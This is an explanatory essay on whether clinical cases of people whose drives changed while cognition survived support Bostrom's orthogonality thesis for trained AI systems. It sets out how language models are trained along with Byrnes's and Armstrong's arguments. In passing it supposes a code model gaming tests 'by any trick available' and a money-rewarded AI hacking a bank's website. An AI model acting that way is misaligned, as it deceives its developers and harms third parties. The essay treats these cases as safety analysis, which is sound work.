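# Why human dissociations between drives and cognition may not transfer to trained AI systems

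## What is the argument from human cases to AI?

Some people lack a motive that nearly everyone else has, such as fear or concern for others, and can still reason well. Writers on AI safety have cited them as evidence that a machine could be highly intelligent and care nothing about human welfare. *Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) describes one such man, J.S., an electrical engineer who had injured the front of his brain. He hit nurses and never expressed regret about it, and he once kept pushing a patient around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. Yet his IQ scores were average (98 verbal, 92 non-verbal), and he scored between the 50th and 75th percentile on Raven's Advanced Matrices, a hard test of abstract reasoning.

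A drive is a standing source of motivation, such as hunger, fear or concern for others, that makes some outcomes attractive or aversive in themselves. People also do many things only for the sake of something else. For example, most people file a tax return to stay out of trouble, but hardly anyone has a drive to file one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he objects to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's earlier use of "basic drives" for tendencies that any advanced AI would show unless something counteracted them. Bostrom argues that "drive" suggests an inner tug that willpower can sometimes resist. An AI system that gathers money because money helps with almost any project has what he calls an instrumental goal, and it need not have a drive for money.

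Cognition is the ability to perceive, learn, remember, reason and plan, whatever a person uses these abilities for. A dissociation is a case in which one function changes or disappears while another stays largely intact. In J.S.'s case, some cognitive abilities were impaired too. His reading score suggested that his intellect was in the superior range before the injury, but he failed several tests of executive function (the planning and restraint of one's own behaviour). He guessed that a pint of milk weighs seven pounds. When asked to end a sentence about a captain and his sinking vessel with a word that did not fit, he could not hold back "ship". Blair and Cipolotti also tested a second patient, C.L.A., who did badly on the same kind of test but showed no antisocial behaviour, so poor executive function alone does not seem to produce J.S.'s callousness.

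A double dissociation would be better evidence. In a double dissociation, one change impairs function A and spares B, and another impairs B and spares A. A single dissociation may only mean that A is more fragile than B, and the reverse case rules that out. J.S. and C.L.A. do not quite form a double dissociation, because J.S. had both impairments.

It is also unclear whether J.S. lost a drive or an ability, since either loss can cause callous behaviour. Blair and Cipolotti lean towards a lost ability, suggesting that he could no longer anticipate other people's anger and other negative reactions. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, found that in a laboratory task, patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes chose to empathise about as often as healthy people did.

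### The orthogonality thesis

Such cases are supposed to support a claim about AI, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible, to use Bostrom's examples.

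Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This is narrower than rationality as many philosophers use the word, and he illustrates the difference with a character invented by Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still plan flawlessly around his preference, which is enough to count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, even if a fully rational agent would have to be moral, an agent could lack whatever faculty that requires and still be very good at achieving its goals.

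This argument draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, knowledge alone will not make a machine care about people. Bostrom does not rely on Hume's view, however. He argues that it would be enough if an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce.

The thesis needs some qualifying, as its defenders accept. A very simple system could not hold a very complex goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, said that the thesis "taken literally, is false". Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that merely checking them would cripple the agent. He defended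 the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any of the remaining goals.

Read strictly, the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. A machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician and whose only final goal is to print more digits of pi counts as possible if it could exist, however hard it would be to build and even if no one ever builds it. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

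The independence claim is much stronger. It holds that, among the systems that actually get made, a system's intelligence is little help in predicting its goals. If developers released a hundred AI systems next year and someone ranked them by intelligence, the claim implies that the ranking would be almost no help in guessing which ones care about their users' welfare as an end in itself.

A kind of mind can be possible but unlikely to be made, because what gets made depends on the process that makes it. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives the example of a species that strives for its own extinction, which is possible but which natural selection is very unlikely to produce. Bostrom himself thinks that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but this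 judgement about likelihood does not follow from the claim that such an AI is possible.

In practice, the wording shifts between the two claims. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) describes the thesis as holding that intelligence and final goals are "independent variables", which a statistician would take for the independence claim. It then explains this to mean that any level of intelligence *could* go with any goal, which is the possibility claim. Even Armstrong summarises Bostrom in terms of independence before arguing for his own narrower version. He claims only modest practical value for that version, mainly as a warning to people who build AI that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

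### From people to machines

Armstrong's paper begins with clever people whose ethics differed. Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and the microbiologist Shirō Ishii ran Japan's biological warfare unit during the Second World War. Armstrong takes these differences as a hint that intelligence does little to determine a person's ethics. Cases like J.S. seem to show this more clearly, because a particular motive appears to be lost while much of the intellect remains. The argument from such cases to AI has the following steps.

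1. In some humans a drive is absent or altered while cognition is largely intact.
2. So that drive is not necessary for human intelligence.
3. So it is not necessary for intelligence in an AI system. *(The disputed step.)*
4. So an AI system may be highly capable and lack that drive.

Step 1 is a question for clinicians. Step 4 adds little to step 3 if "may" means only that such a system is possible, but reading it as "probably will" requires further premises. The dispute is over the transfer, which is the move from a finding about human brains in step 2 to a conclusion about trained AI systems in step 3. Human brains were shaped by evolution and all follow roughly one plan, whereas engineers produce AI systems by other means.

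Armstrong argues that if any human has ever had a goal, however niche or pathological, then people who can build AI at all could build one with the same goal. This premise would justify arguing from human cases to AI. He gives three reasons for it. An AI could be a digital copy of a particular person's brain, which would presumably keep that person's goals. Evolution has already produced human-like agents once, so a similar process could do it again. And since the human mind is the only working model of general intelligence, he expected designers to stay as close to it as they could.

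Steven Byrnes, who researches the brain's algorithms and their implications for AI safety, makes a more guarded version of the argument in the talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*. He observes that high-functioning sociopaths exist, and infers that it is at least possible to run brain-like algorithms on computer chips without any built-in motivation towards compassion or friendship. He also thinks it is easier to leave compassion out than to include it, because someone would have to write it into the system and nobody yet knows how.

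Much of this argument depends on what "brain-like" means. Byrnes uses the phrase for systems that learn a predictive model of the world and use rewards to decide what to do with it, which is how he thinks the brain works. He says his work may be less useful if advanced AI turns out to be something else. Step 3 requires a small inference for a copied brain, a somewhat larger one for a machine built on the brain's principles, and a larger one still for a language model, which learns mainly by predicting text.

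Others reject the view that intelligence and values are separable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for this reason. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what a creature learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

The transfer argument often appears alongside a different comparison between AI and psychopathy. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) likens the empathy that chatbots display to the simulated empathy of a psychopath, and quotes Lo and Ross, who call language models "inherently sociopathic". That comparison is a judgment about existing systems, based on the belief that they have no feelings. The transfer argument doesn't depend on that belief, because its conclusion is only that a capable system without a given drive could exist. It would hold equally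 well if every chatbot now in use cared deeply about its users.

### How developers make a language model

Whether step 3 holds for today's systems depends partly on how they are trained. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the network at first produces gibberish. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the output is useful.

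Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage. Developers take an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this forecast with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, normally

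penalty = −log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right token. If the text reads "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6 (with natural logarithms); at 0.9 it falls to about 0.1. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. No part of the penalty mentions facts, grammar or motives. The network picks up whatever helps it to predict the text, and that includes how people who want various things tend to talk and act.

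A pretrained model continues text, so it is not yet a helpful assistant. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, as a web page might. Post-training is later training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers can train it to predict examples of good answers. They can also have people or another AI model pick the better of two answers, and train the model towards the preferred kind. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, they can check results automatically and reward the answers that pass.

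The last two methods usually involve reinforcement learning, in which an agent (here the model) acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A child who touches a hot stove and then avoids it has learned in roughly this way. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. Byrnes uses AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, to show why the reward function matters. AlphaZero becomes very good at winning at chess when it is rewarded for winning, but it would learn to lose if it were rewarded for losing.

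The reward function is part of the training set-up and can only score what the agent does, so it is separate from whatever the agent comes to want. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model might come to aim at writing correct code or at passing the tests by any trick available, or it might acquire habits too loose to count as an aim. All three get the same score as long as the tests pass. After training, the developers deploy the weights without the reward function, and what the model then pursues, if anything, depends on what training has left in those weights.

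## What do the human cases show?

J.S. is a poor test of whether a drive can change while cognition survives, because his injury also harmed his executive function. Doctors and psychologists have studied cleaner cases, in which a drive is weak, missing, or far stronger than normal. But some researchers who carefully measured a change in a drive hardly tested the patients' cognition.

### Psychopathy

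Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes callousness, a lack of remorse, deceitfulness and impulsivity. Researchers most often measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist, which the psychologist Robert Hare designed for prisoners. Factor 1 covers how a person deals with others and feels about them, including glib charm and lack of remorse, and Factor 2 covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Only part of Factor 1 concerns a missing drive, so someone can have a high total score and still have some concern for others.

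*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) pooled 105 correlations between IQ and psychopathy, from 27,094 people in prisons, clinics and the general population, and found an average correlation of −0.07. At that correlation, people whose psychopathy scores are one standard deviation above the mean would average about one IQ point below the mean, and psychopathy would account for half of one per cent of the variation in IQ. This does not support the view of Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first formal criteria for psychopathy in 1941 and thought the psychopath "usually more clever than the average person" (quoted in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*).

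An earlier meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) found no association between psychopathy and intelligence, but it left out prisoners and psychiatric patients. A 2021 meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, drew on 143 studies of psychopathy and two related traits. According to Mètode's *Hannibal Lecter*, it found that people with more psychopathic traits tend to be slightly less intelligent.

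Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between psychopathy and intelligence in samples of women and no significant correlation in samples of men. Factor 2 had a correlation of −0.09 with IQ, while Factor 1 had almost none (0.005). The Factor 1 result may come from two effects that cancel out. In the published version of the meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), the team split the factors further and found that charm and manipulation went with higher intelligence, while callousness and shallow emotion went with lower intelligence. Callousness is the trait closest to a missing drive, so the people most relevant to the argument may be slightly below average in intelligence.

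Researchers also dispute how much concern for others is missing in psychopathy. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who wrote *Psychopathy Unmasked*, argues that people with the diagnosis do as well as anyone else in empathy experiments, and that measurements of heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity do not show the shallow emotions that the diagnosis implies (reported in Cooperman, 2026, *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*). This is hard to reconcile with *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, which lists several experiments with the opposite result. People with psychopathy had weaker skin responses before something unpleasant happened, and they were worse at recognising fear in faces and voices.

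The two sides may partly be talking about different things. The experiments on that list mostly concern fear, and someone could feel little fear but still care about other people. The ability to recognise an emotion is also different from the drive to care about it, and a torturer may read his victim's distress perfectly well without caring about it. On present evidence, people with psychopathy have less concern for others, but how much less is disputed, and nobody has shown that they have none.

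### Patient S.M.

The case of a woman known as S.M. comes closer than correlations across thousands of people to showing what happens when one person loses one drive. A rare condition, Urbach–Wiethe disease, destroyed both her amygdalae, brain structures that help produce fear. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, tried to frighten her when she was 44. They report that her IQ, memory, language and perception were in the normal range, though they give no IQ score.

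S.M. had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. When they took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes and asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, even though the staff had warned her that those might bite. She also tried to touch a tarantula, and someone had to stop her. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house she led the way, laughed at the actors in monster costumes and poked one of them in the head, and her fear rating stayed at 0.

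The team also showed her film clips. Funny clips amused her and disgusting ones disgusted her, but frightening ones did not scare her, although she remarked that most people would find them scary. So she knew what was frightening, but this knowledge did not make her keep away from it.

For three months, S.M. also carried an electronic diary and rated her mood on 50 emotion words three times a day. Across 156 entries, she consistently gave "afraid", "scared", "nervous" and "fearful" the lowest possible rating. She did the same for "guilty" and "ashamed", so her deficit may extend somewhat beyond fear. She still reported anger, sadness and the other basic emotions.

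A later experiment showed that S.M. can feel fear. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes how she and two other women with amygdala damage each took one deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which can make people feel that they are suffocating. All three panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. The women gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks, and S.M. cried for help. Before the test, however, the three patients showed no fear, while many of the volunteers had begun to sweat.

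Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, retested the other two women, identical twins, with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race. Both twins became anxious and one had a full panic attack, as did 4 of 15 healthy women. Infusing salt water had no such effect. The twin who did not panic reported no breathlessness, unlike every healthy woman who received the same dose. She may have stayed calmer because she did not notice what was happening in her body.

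S.M. can therefore still feel fear in response to signals from inside her body, but external dangers almost never trigger it. This has led some neuroscientists to doubt that the amygdala produces the feeling of fear. Joseph LeDoux told Nature (2013) that there is plenty of evidence that the amygdala is involved in responses to threat, but very little that it generates conscious fear. S.M. is also not typical of everyone with amygdala damage. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that half of the reported patients recognise fear in others normally, and that one patient expressed a normal range of emotion.

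### Apathy after damage to the basal ganglia

S.M. lost most of one emotion, but damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can weaken all kinds of motivation. In the most severe form, called auto-activation deficit, patients start almost nothing on their own and may describe their minds as empty, yet they can still act when someone prompts them.

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes K.D., a 41-year-old man who developed severe apathy after strokes on both sides of the basal ganglia. He had been outgoing, but now spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He scored 8 out of 12 on an apathy scale, where anything above 4 is abnormal. He was not depressed, and his verbal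 and non-verbal IQ were normal.

The researchers tested his response to money with a game. K.D. watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and then had to move his eyes to a target as quickly as he could. The reward for each trial was

reward = 150 × e^(−*t*/100) pence,

where *t* is the delay after the green light in milliseconds. Most people take about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, and by then the reward is down to about 20 pence. To win more, a player has to guess when green will come and prepare the movement in advance, at the risk of a 10-pence fine for moving too soon.

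Healthy volunteers moved early on 42 per cent of trials, and about half of those movements were well timed. K.D. moved early on 8 per cent of trials, and 2.2 per cent of all his movements were well timed. The volunteers moved early more often as the session went on, whereas K.D. did not. His IQ was normal, but he did not learn to earn more money in a very simple game.

K.D. played again an hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into the chemical messenger dopamine. His early movements rose from 14 per cent at the start of the session to 43 per cent at the end, and he won more money. Six volunteers who played a second session without the drug showed no such rise, but they had already learned to move early, so comparing K.D. with them only partly tests whether he just needed more practice. Ropinirole, which stimulates dopamine receptors directly, later worked even better.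 K.D. became more motivated and more sociable, so the strokes had weakened his motivation without destroying it.

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes three years of follow-up with L.D., who was worse off. At 26 he took an overdose of heroin, and his circulation collapsed. When he woke after 15 days in a coma, he neither spoke nor did anything unless prompted. He could raise his faint voice for a while if asked. He said that his mind was completely empty.

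L.D.'s cognition was also impaired. Fifteen months after the overdose, his abstract reasoning was average, with a score of 99 on Raven's matrices, but he recalled 15 items without a cue on a memory test where healthy people recall about 39. By 36 months, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive had improved by about 75 per cent. He chose films to watch, went shopping and had dreams again. Over the same period, his Raven's score had fallen to 92 and his recall to 13.

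Riveros and colleagues conclude that L.D.'s motivation recovered while his cognitive problems stayed much the same. This is broadly right, though a few abilities improved. For example, when asked to name words beginning with a given letter, he went from 3 words to 9 (healthy people manage about 16). Levodopa had helped K.D. within an hour, but it did not help L.D. even at much higher doses.

Riveros and colleagues cite rarer evidence, a double dissociation between motivation and executive function, although it rests on two earlier patients. One had damage to the lower part of the pallidum, the structure that K.D.'s strokes had damaged, and became apathetic without any executive problems. The other had damage to the upper part and developed executive problems, but could still start things unprompted.

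### Gambling and buying on Parkinson's drugs

Dopamine agonists like the one that helped K.D. can also increase motivation too much. Doctors prescribe them for Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses cells that make dopamine. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Clinicians call these behaviours impulse control disorders.

Estimates of how common impulse control disorders are among Parkinson's patients vary widely. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, found a range from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent. A German guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, cites a survey of over 3,000 patients in which 14 per cent had at least one such disorder, and a French study in which 46 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists developed one within five years.

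*The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found at least one such behaviour in about 45 per cent of patients. It also counted obsessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication, which may explain some of the difference. Compulsive shopping affected 15.1 per cent and gambling 4.2 per cent.

Every behaviour in the PRISM survey was more common among patients taking dopamine agonists than among those who had never taken them. Most were also more common among current users than among patients who had stopped. Patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but the lower rates among those who had stopped suggest that these behaviours often fade after patients stop taking the drug.

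The drug seems to strengthen an existing inclination rather than create a new one. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* explains that people with Parkinson's disease tend to be cautious and to have little taste for novelty. Those who start to gamble are more likely to be impulsive, or to have a personal or family history of alcohol or drug abuse.

The treatment might instead weaken the patient's restraint and leave the inclination unchanged. The German guideline defines these disorders as a failure to resist an impulse, which fits either explanation, and the 2021 review *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* concludes that the brain's reward and inhibition systems are both involved. There is less reason to call the drive "redirected", because a patient who starts buying things he cannot afford has usually liked buying things before, and has not exchanged some other motive for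 this one.

These surveys counted behaviours and did not test cognition. Martini and colleagues (2018) pooled studies that did, comparing Parkinson's patients with and without impulse control disorders. Those with the disorders were worse at making decisions about rewards and at switching between rules. Parkinson's disease can itself impair cognition, so the fair comparison is with other patients, and even then the separation between drives and cognition is incomplete.

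### Hunger without leptin

Leptin deficiency has a far simpler cause. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, which acts on the brain to reduce appetite. A few children inherit a faulty leptin gene, so they make either no leptin or a form that does not work. They have an intense drive to eat, find food highly rewarding and have trouble feeling full, according to *Hypothalamic obesity*. Fat can make up 55 to 60 per cent of their body weight, although researchers have found no measurable difference in the energy they burn at rest. Doctors first identified the condition in 1997, in two severely obese patients from Pakistan.

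People without working leptin have a stronger hunger drive than normal because they lack the signal that usually restrains it, but doctors can supply leptin. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* describes a nine-year-old girl and her six-year-old brother whose bodies made leptin that did not work. Injections of normal leptin quickly improved their eating, and they lost weight. A 2026 review, *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity*, reports that leptin replacement can reduce hunger dramatically and for a long time.

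In a related condition, people make normal leptin but have a faulty receptor for it, and extra leptin does not reduce their hunger, as *Leptin Receptor b (LEPRb) Mutations Disrupt Hypothalamic Control of the Reproductive Axis* explains. This helps to confirm the cause and makes it unlikely that the injections work only because patients and their families expect them to.

Leptin deficiency is weaker evidence of a drive changing by itself than it first appears. It disrupts puberty and the immune system as well as increasing appetite, and the doctors who treat it have mostly recorded appetite and weight. Paz-Filho and colleagues (2008) did test cognition, in a five-year-old boy with the condition. Before treatment he was behind for his age in most of the abilities they measured, and after two years of leptin he was developing faster in most of them. A single case without a control is not conclusive,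 since better general health or familiarity with the tests may have helped him. But it gives some reason to think that leptin affects cognitive development as well as hunger.

### Where cognition suffers too

People with a normal IQ can still have serious trouble learning. In aversive conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly follows a harmless signal, such as a tone, with something unpleasant, such as a mild shock. Most people soon begin to sweat at the tone alone. People with psychopathy sweat less, and *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* points out that patients with amygdala damage have a similar deficit.

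S.M.'s lack of fear is severe, and it seems to affect her life outside the laboratory. Feinstein and colleagues report that she has great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations. Assailants have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She also lives in a poor and violent area, so her lack of fear is probably only part of the reason. Still, she largely lacks the fright that teaches most people which places and people to avoid.

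It is less clear that a lack of concern for others harms cognition in the same way. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* reports on offenders who played a gambling game with dice. Those with more antisocial traits made riskier choices (a correlation of −0.35 with a score for safe play), but neither callousness nor intelligence was significantly related to the choices. The poor decisions common in psychopathy may therefore come mostly from impulsivity, which many callous people also have.

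A patient known as E.V.R., whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, showed a stark gap between test scores and everyday decisions. He was an accountant who had surgery for a brain tumour at 35, which left him with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. His IQ afterwards was well above average, and he passed the standard tests of frontal lobe function. But he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt, and he could not keep a job. He might spend hours deciding where to have dinner, comparing menus and seating plans from several restaurants.

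E.V.R. still knew how people ought to behave. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) gave him social problems and moral dilemmas to discuss, he could suggest solutions and foresee their consequences as well as healthy people. Damasio proposes that the options no longer felt good or bad to E.V.R., so he had little basis for choosing between them. If this is right, weakening a person's emotional responses can impair their decisions about their own life while leaving their reasoning about hypothetical cases intact.

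IQ scores depend partly on motivation. Duckworth and colleagues (2011) pooled 46 samples, with about 2,000 people, from experiments that offered some test-takers money or another reward for doing well. The incentives raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations on average, or nearly 10 IQ points, and people with lower baseline scores gained more. Bates and Gignac (2022) found a much smaller effect in three randomised experiments with 1,201 healthy adults. It was equivalent to about 2.5 points and was not statistically significant in any single experiment.

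Even the smaller estimate would matter for psychopathy, where a difference of one standard deviation in the trait goes with a difference of only about one IQ point. Callous people might score slightly lower only because they care less about pleasing the examiner.

Severe apathy presents the opposite difficulty. During an IQ test, the examiner sets each problem and waits for an answer, which is the kind of prompting that gets patients with auto-activation deficit to act. K.D.'s normal IQ therefore shows what he could do when asked, but is a poor guide to how much he thought on his own at home, where his music system was still in its boxes.

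The table sets out what changed in each case and what researchers know about the patients' cognition.

| Case | Drive changed | Cognition spared | Cognition not spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Concern for others and fear: weakened, by a disputed amount | IQ, almost entirely (correlation −0.07) | Learning from unpleasant events; recognising fear in others |
| S.M. (both amygdalae) | Fear of outside dangers: nearly absent. Fear from inside the body: present | IQ, memory, language and perception in the normal range | Aversive conditioning; noticing and learning to avoid threats; recognising fear in faces |
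| K.D. (basal ganglia) | Motivation in general: weakened, then partly restored by drugs | Verbal and non-verbal IQ | Learning to earn more in a game with money |
| L.D. (basal ganglia) | Self-started activity: nearly absent, then much recovered | Abstract reasoning, roughly average | Memory, verbal fluency and executive function |
| Leptin deficiency | Hunger: strengthened, and reduced by replacement | Unclear, with few tests | Development behind his age in one boy, faster after treatment |
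| Dopamine agonists in Parkinson's disease | Gambling, buying, eating or sex: strengthened, perhaps with weaker restraint | Unclear from the surveys | Decisions about rewards; switching between rules |
| E.V.R. (ventromedial prefrontal cortex) | Emotional pull of options: weakened, on Damasio's account | High IQ; reasoning about social and moral problems | Decisions in his own life |

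## How far do the human cases support the orthogonality thesis?

The human cases are good evidence that a person can be intelligent even when some of the usual human drives are weak or absent. They are much weaker evidence for the orthogonality thesis, which covers almost any final goal, including many that no human has ever had. They hardly support the independence claim, because a few unusual people cannot show how intelligence and goals are related in general.

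### Which drives does intelligence need?

Steven Byrnes gives a detailed version of the argument in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post that he last revised in January 2026. He is concerned with inborn drives, so wanting to get out of debt does not count, because a person first has to learn what debt is. Byrnes sorts the drives that someone could build into a brain-like AI into three groups:

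- Drives that a mind needs in order to become generally intelligent at all. Byrnes suggests curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and speech, since a machine with nothing but curiosity might study the shapes of clouds forever.
- All the other drives of a typical human, such as compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders.
- Drives that no human or animal has, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account.

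Byrnes counts compassion, guilt and the other social instincts among the drives that intelligence doesn't need. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths very well, and says they understood language, mathematics, science and themselves, and could carry out elaborate plans. He argues that people would readily call an AI generally intelligent if it could do everything such a person can. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia, and S.M., the woman without amygdalae. They all have general intelligence, but their social instincts differ from those of most people and from each other's.

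These examples vary in how well they support the thesis. Schizophrenia often impairs memory and attention, so it is a poor example of a drive changing while cognition stays intact. Many autistic people care deeply about others, so autism shows that social instincts can be unusual, but not that concern for others can be missing. Byrnes describes S.M. as more or less lacking negative social emotions, but her mood diary only partly supports this, since she reported anger and sadness. The sociopaths are the most relevant example, but Byrnes knew them personally and did not test them.

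Byrnes still makes the useful observation that sociopaths can correctly answer questions about what is honourable or just, but are not motivated by the answers. He cites Jon Ronson's *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach psychopaths empathy. They learned to fake it better and used that skill to manipulate people. Byrnes concludes that an agent with no drive that could make ethical behaviour attractive will behave ethically only when that serves some other purpose, such as winning allies.

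### What one case can refute

One highly intelligent person without concern for others would refute the claim that nothing can be highly intelligent without such concern. Because the claim covers humans as well as AI, the refutation would hold even if brains and language models had nothing important in common and no findings about one transferred to the other.

Someone who believes that high intelligence requires concern for others could instead make a narrower claim, for example that no *language model* can become highly intelligent without such concern. A human case does not refute this, because no human is a language model. It would be evidence against the narrower claim only if language models resemble brains in the relevant way, which is disputed.

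How much of the drive is missing also matters. Byrnes thinks high-functioning sociopaths have some social instincts, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. He suggests that everyone has much the same circuits for these instincts, but that their strength varies widely and a drive can be so weak that it is effectively absent. That may be true, but researchers have shown only that people with psychopathy have less concern for others than usual. The cases therefore refute the claim that intelligence requires a normal amount of concern for others, but not the claim that it requires a little.

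Byrnes goes further and finds it very hard to believe that *any* aspect of the social instincts is essential. But each of his examples lacks only some of them. A person can live without the left kidney or the right one, but not without both. Similarly, a mind might manage without compassion or shame, but still need some social instinct to take an interest in other people and learn from them. Ruling this out would require an intelligent person with no social instincts at all, and nobody seems to have found one.

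A drive might also be necessary for acquiring an ability but not for keeping it. Byrnes makes this point about curiosity. An AI that already knows a great deal could look for new information because it helps with a goal, such as designing a better solar cell, and would no longer need to enjoy the search. An AI that knows nothing cannot reason this way, so he expects it to need real curiosity early in training.

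The same may be true of other drives. J.S., K.D. and E.V.R. were adults when they fell ill or were injured, and they had already learned to speak, read and do their jobs. Their cases show that much of a person's cognition can survive the loss of a drive, but not that it could have developed without that drive. Psychopathy is better evidence here because callous traits often appear in childhood. But a callous child usually grows up among parents and teachers who care about children, and learns a lot from them.

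The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a critic of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that some abilities can't exist, or can't be learned, without particular final goals. The human cases make such a dependence less plausible for fear and normal levels of compassion, but leave it open for curiosity.

The independence claim needs a different kind of evidence. Applied to concern for others, it says roughly that

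P(concern | high intelligence) = P(concern),

where P(concern) is the share of all the systems people make that care about others, and the left side is the share among the highly intelligent ones. A single highly intelligent system without concern shows that the left side is less than 1. It does not show that the two sides are equal. Suppose that developers make a million highly intelligent systems and all but one of them care about people, while only half of the less intelligent systems do. Intelligence would then not require concern for others, but it would be an excellent sign of it.

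So a case like S.M.'s or a sociopath's can be strong evidence against a claim of necessity while providing almost no evidence for independence. Testing independence would require comparing many systems of the kind that people actually build.

### Goals that no human has had

Bostrom's thesis also covers goals such as counting grains of sand for ever. Illness and injury can remove, weaken or strengthen a human drive, but none of the cases involves an entirely new one. S.M. lost most of her fear but did not gain a new drive. The Parkinson's patients who gambled or shopped compulsively were pursuing pleasures that many healthy people enjoy.

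In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) suggests that the nearest human equivalent of an AI that wants only paperclips is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose. The addict is single-minded, but what he wants still depends on ordinary human feelings, since heroin relieves pain and gives pleasure.

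The third group of drives in Byrnes's scheme has no human examples by definition, so he argues for it by pointing out that programmers can reward an AI for whatever they like. He expects that a machine-learning researcher ordered to build an AI that makes money would use the bank balance as the reward. He thinks this would work until the AI became clever enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website.

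Byrnes also expects developers to leave compassion out, because he thinks they can build a capable AI without it. This may be right, but the argument is about what engineers find easy and tempting, and it doesn't rely on evidence from sociopaths. It also concerns brain-like AI. When a reader asked whether the helpfulness of current language models counts against it, Byrnes answered that those models are too different from brain-like AI for this to matter.

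Stuart Armstrong also uses human examples mainly as a starting point in his 2013 defence of the thesis. Besides the scientists with their differing ethics, he lists saints, serial killers, firefighters, self-cannibals and the many people who used to enjoy public executions. He then proposes ways to go beyond human goals. For example, one could take an AI that has a saint's goals and reward it for ever more saintly behaviour, or copy a charity worker's devotion to saving lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips", though he admits the second approach is more speculative.

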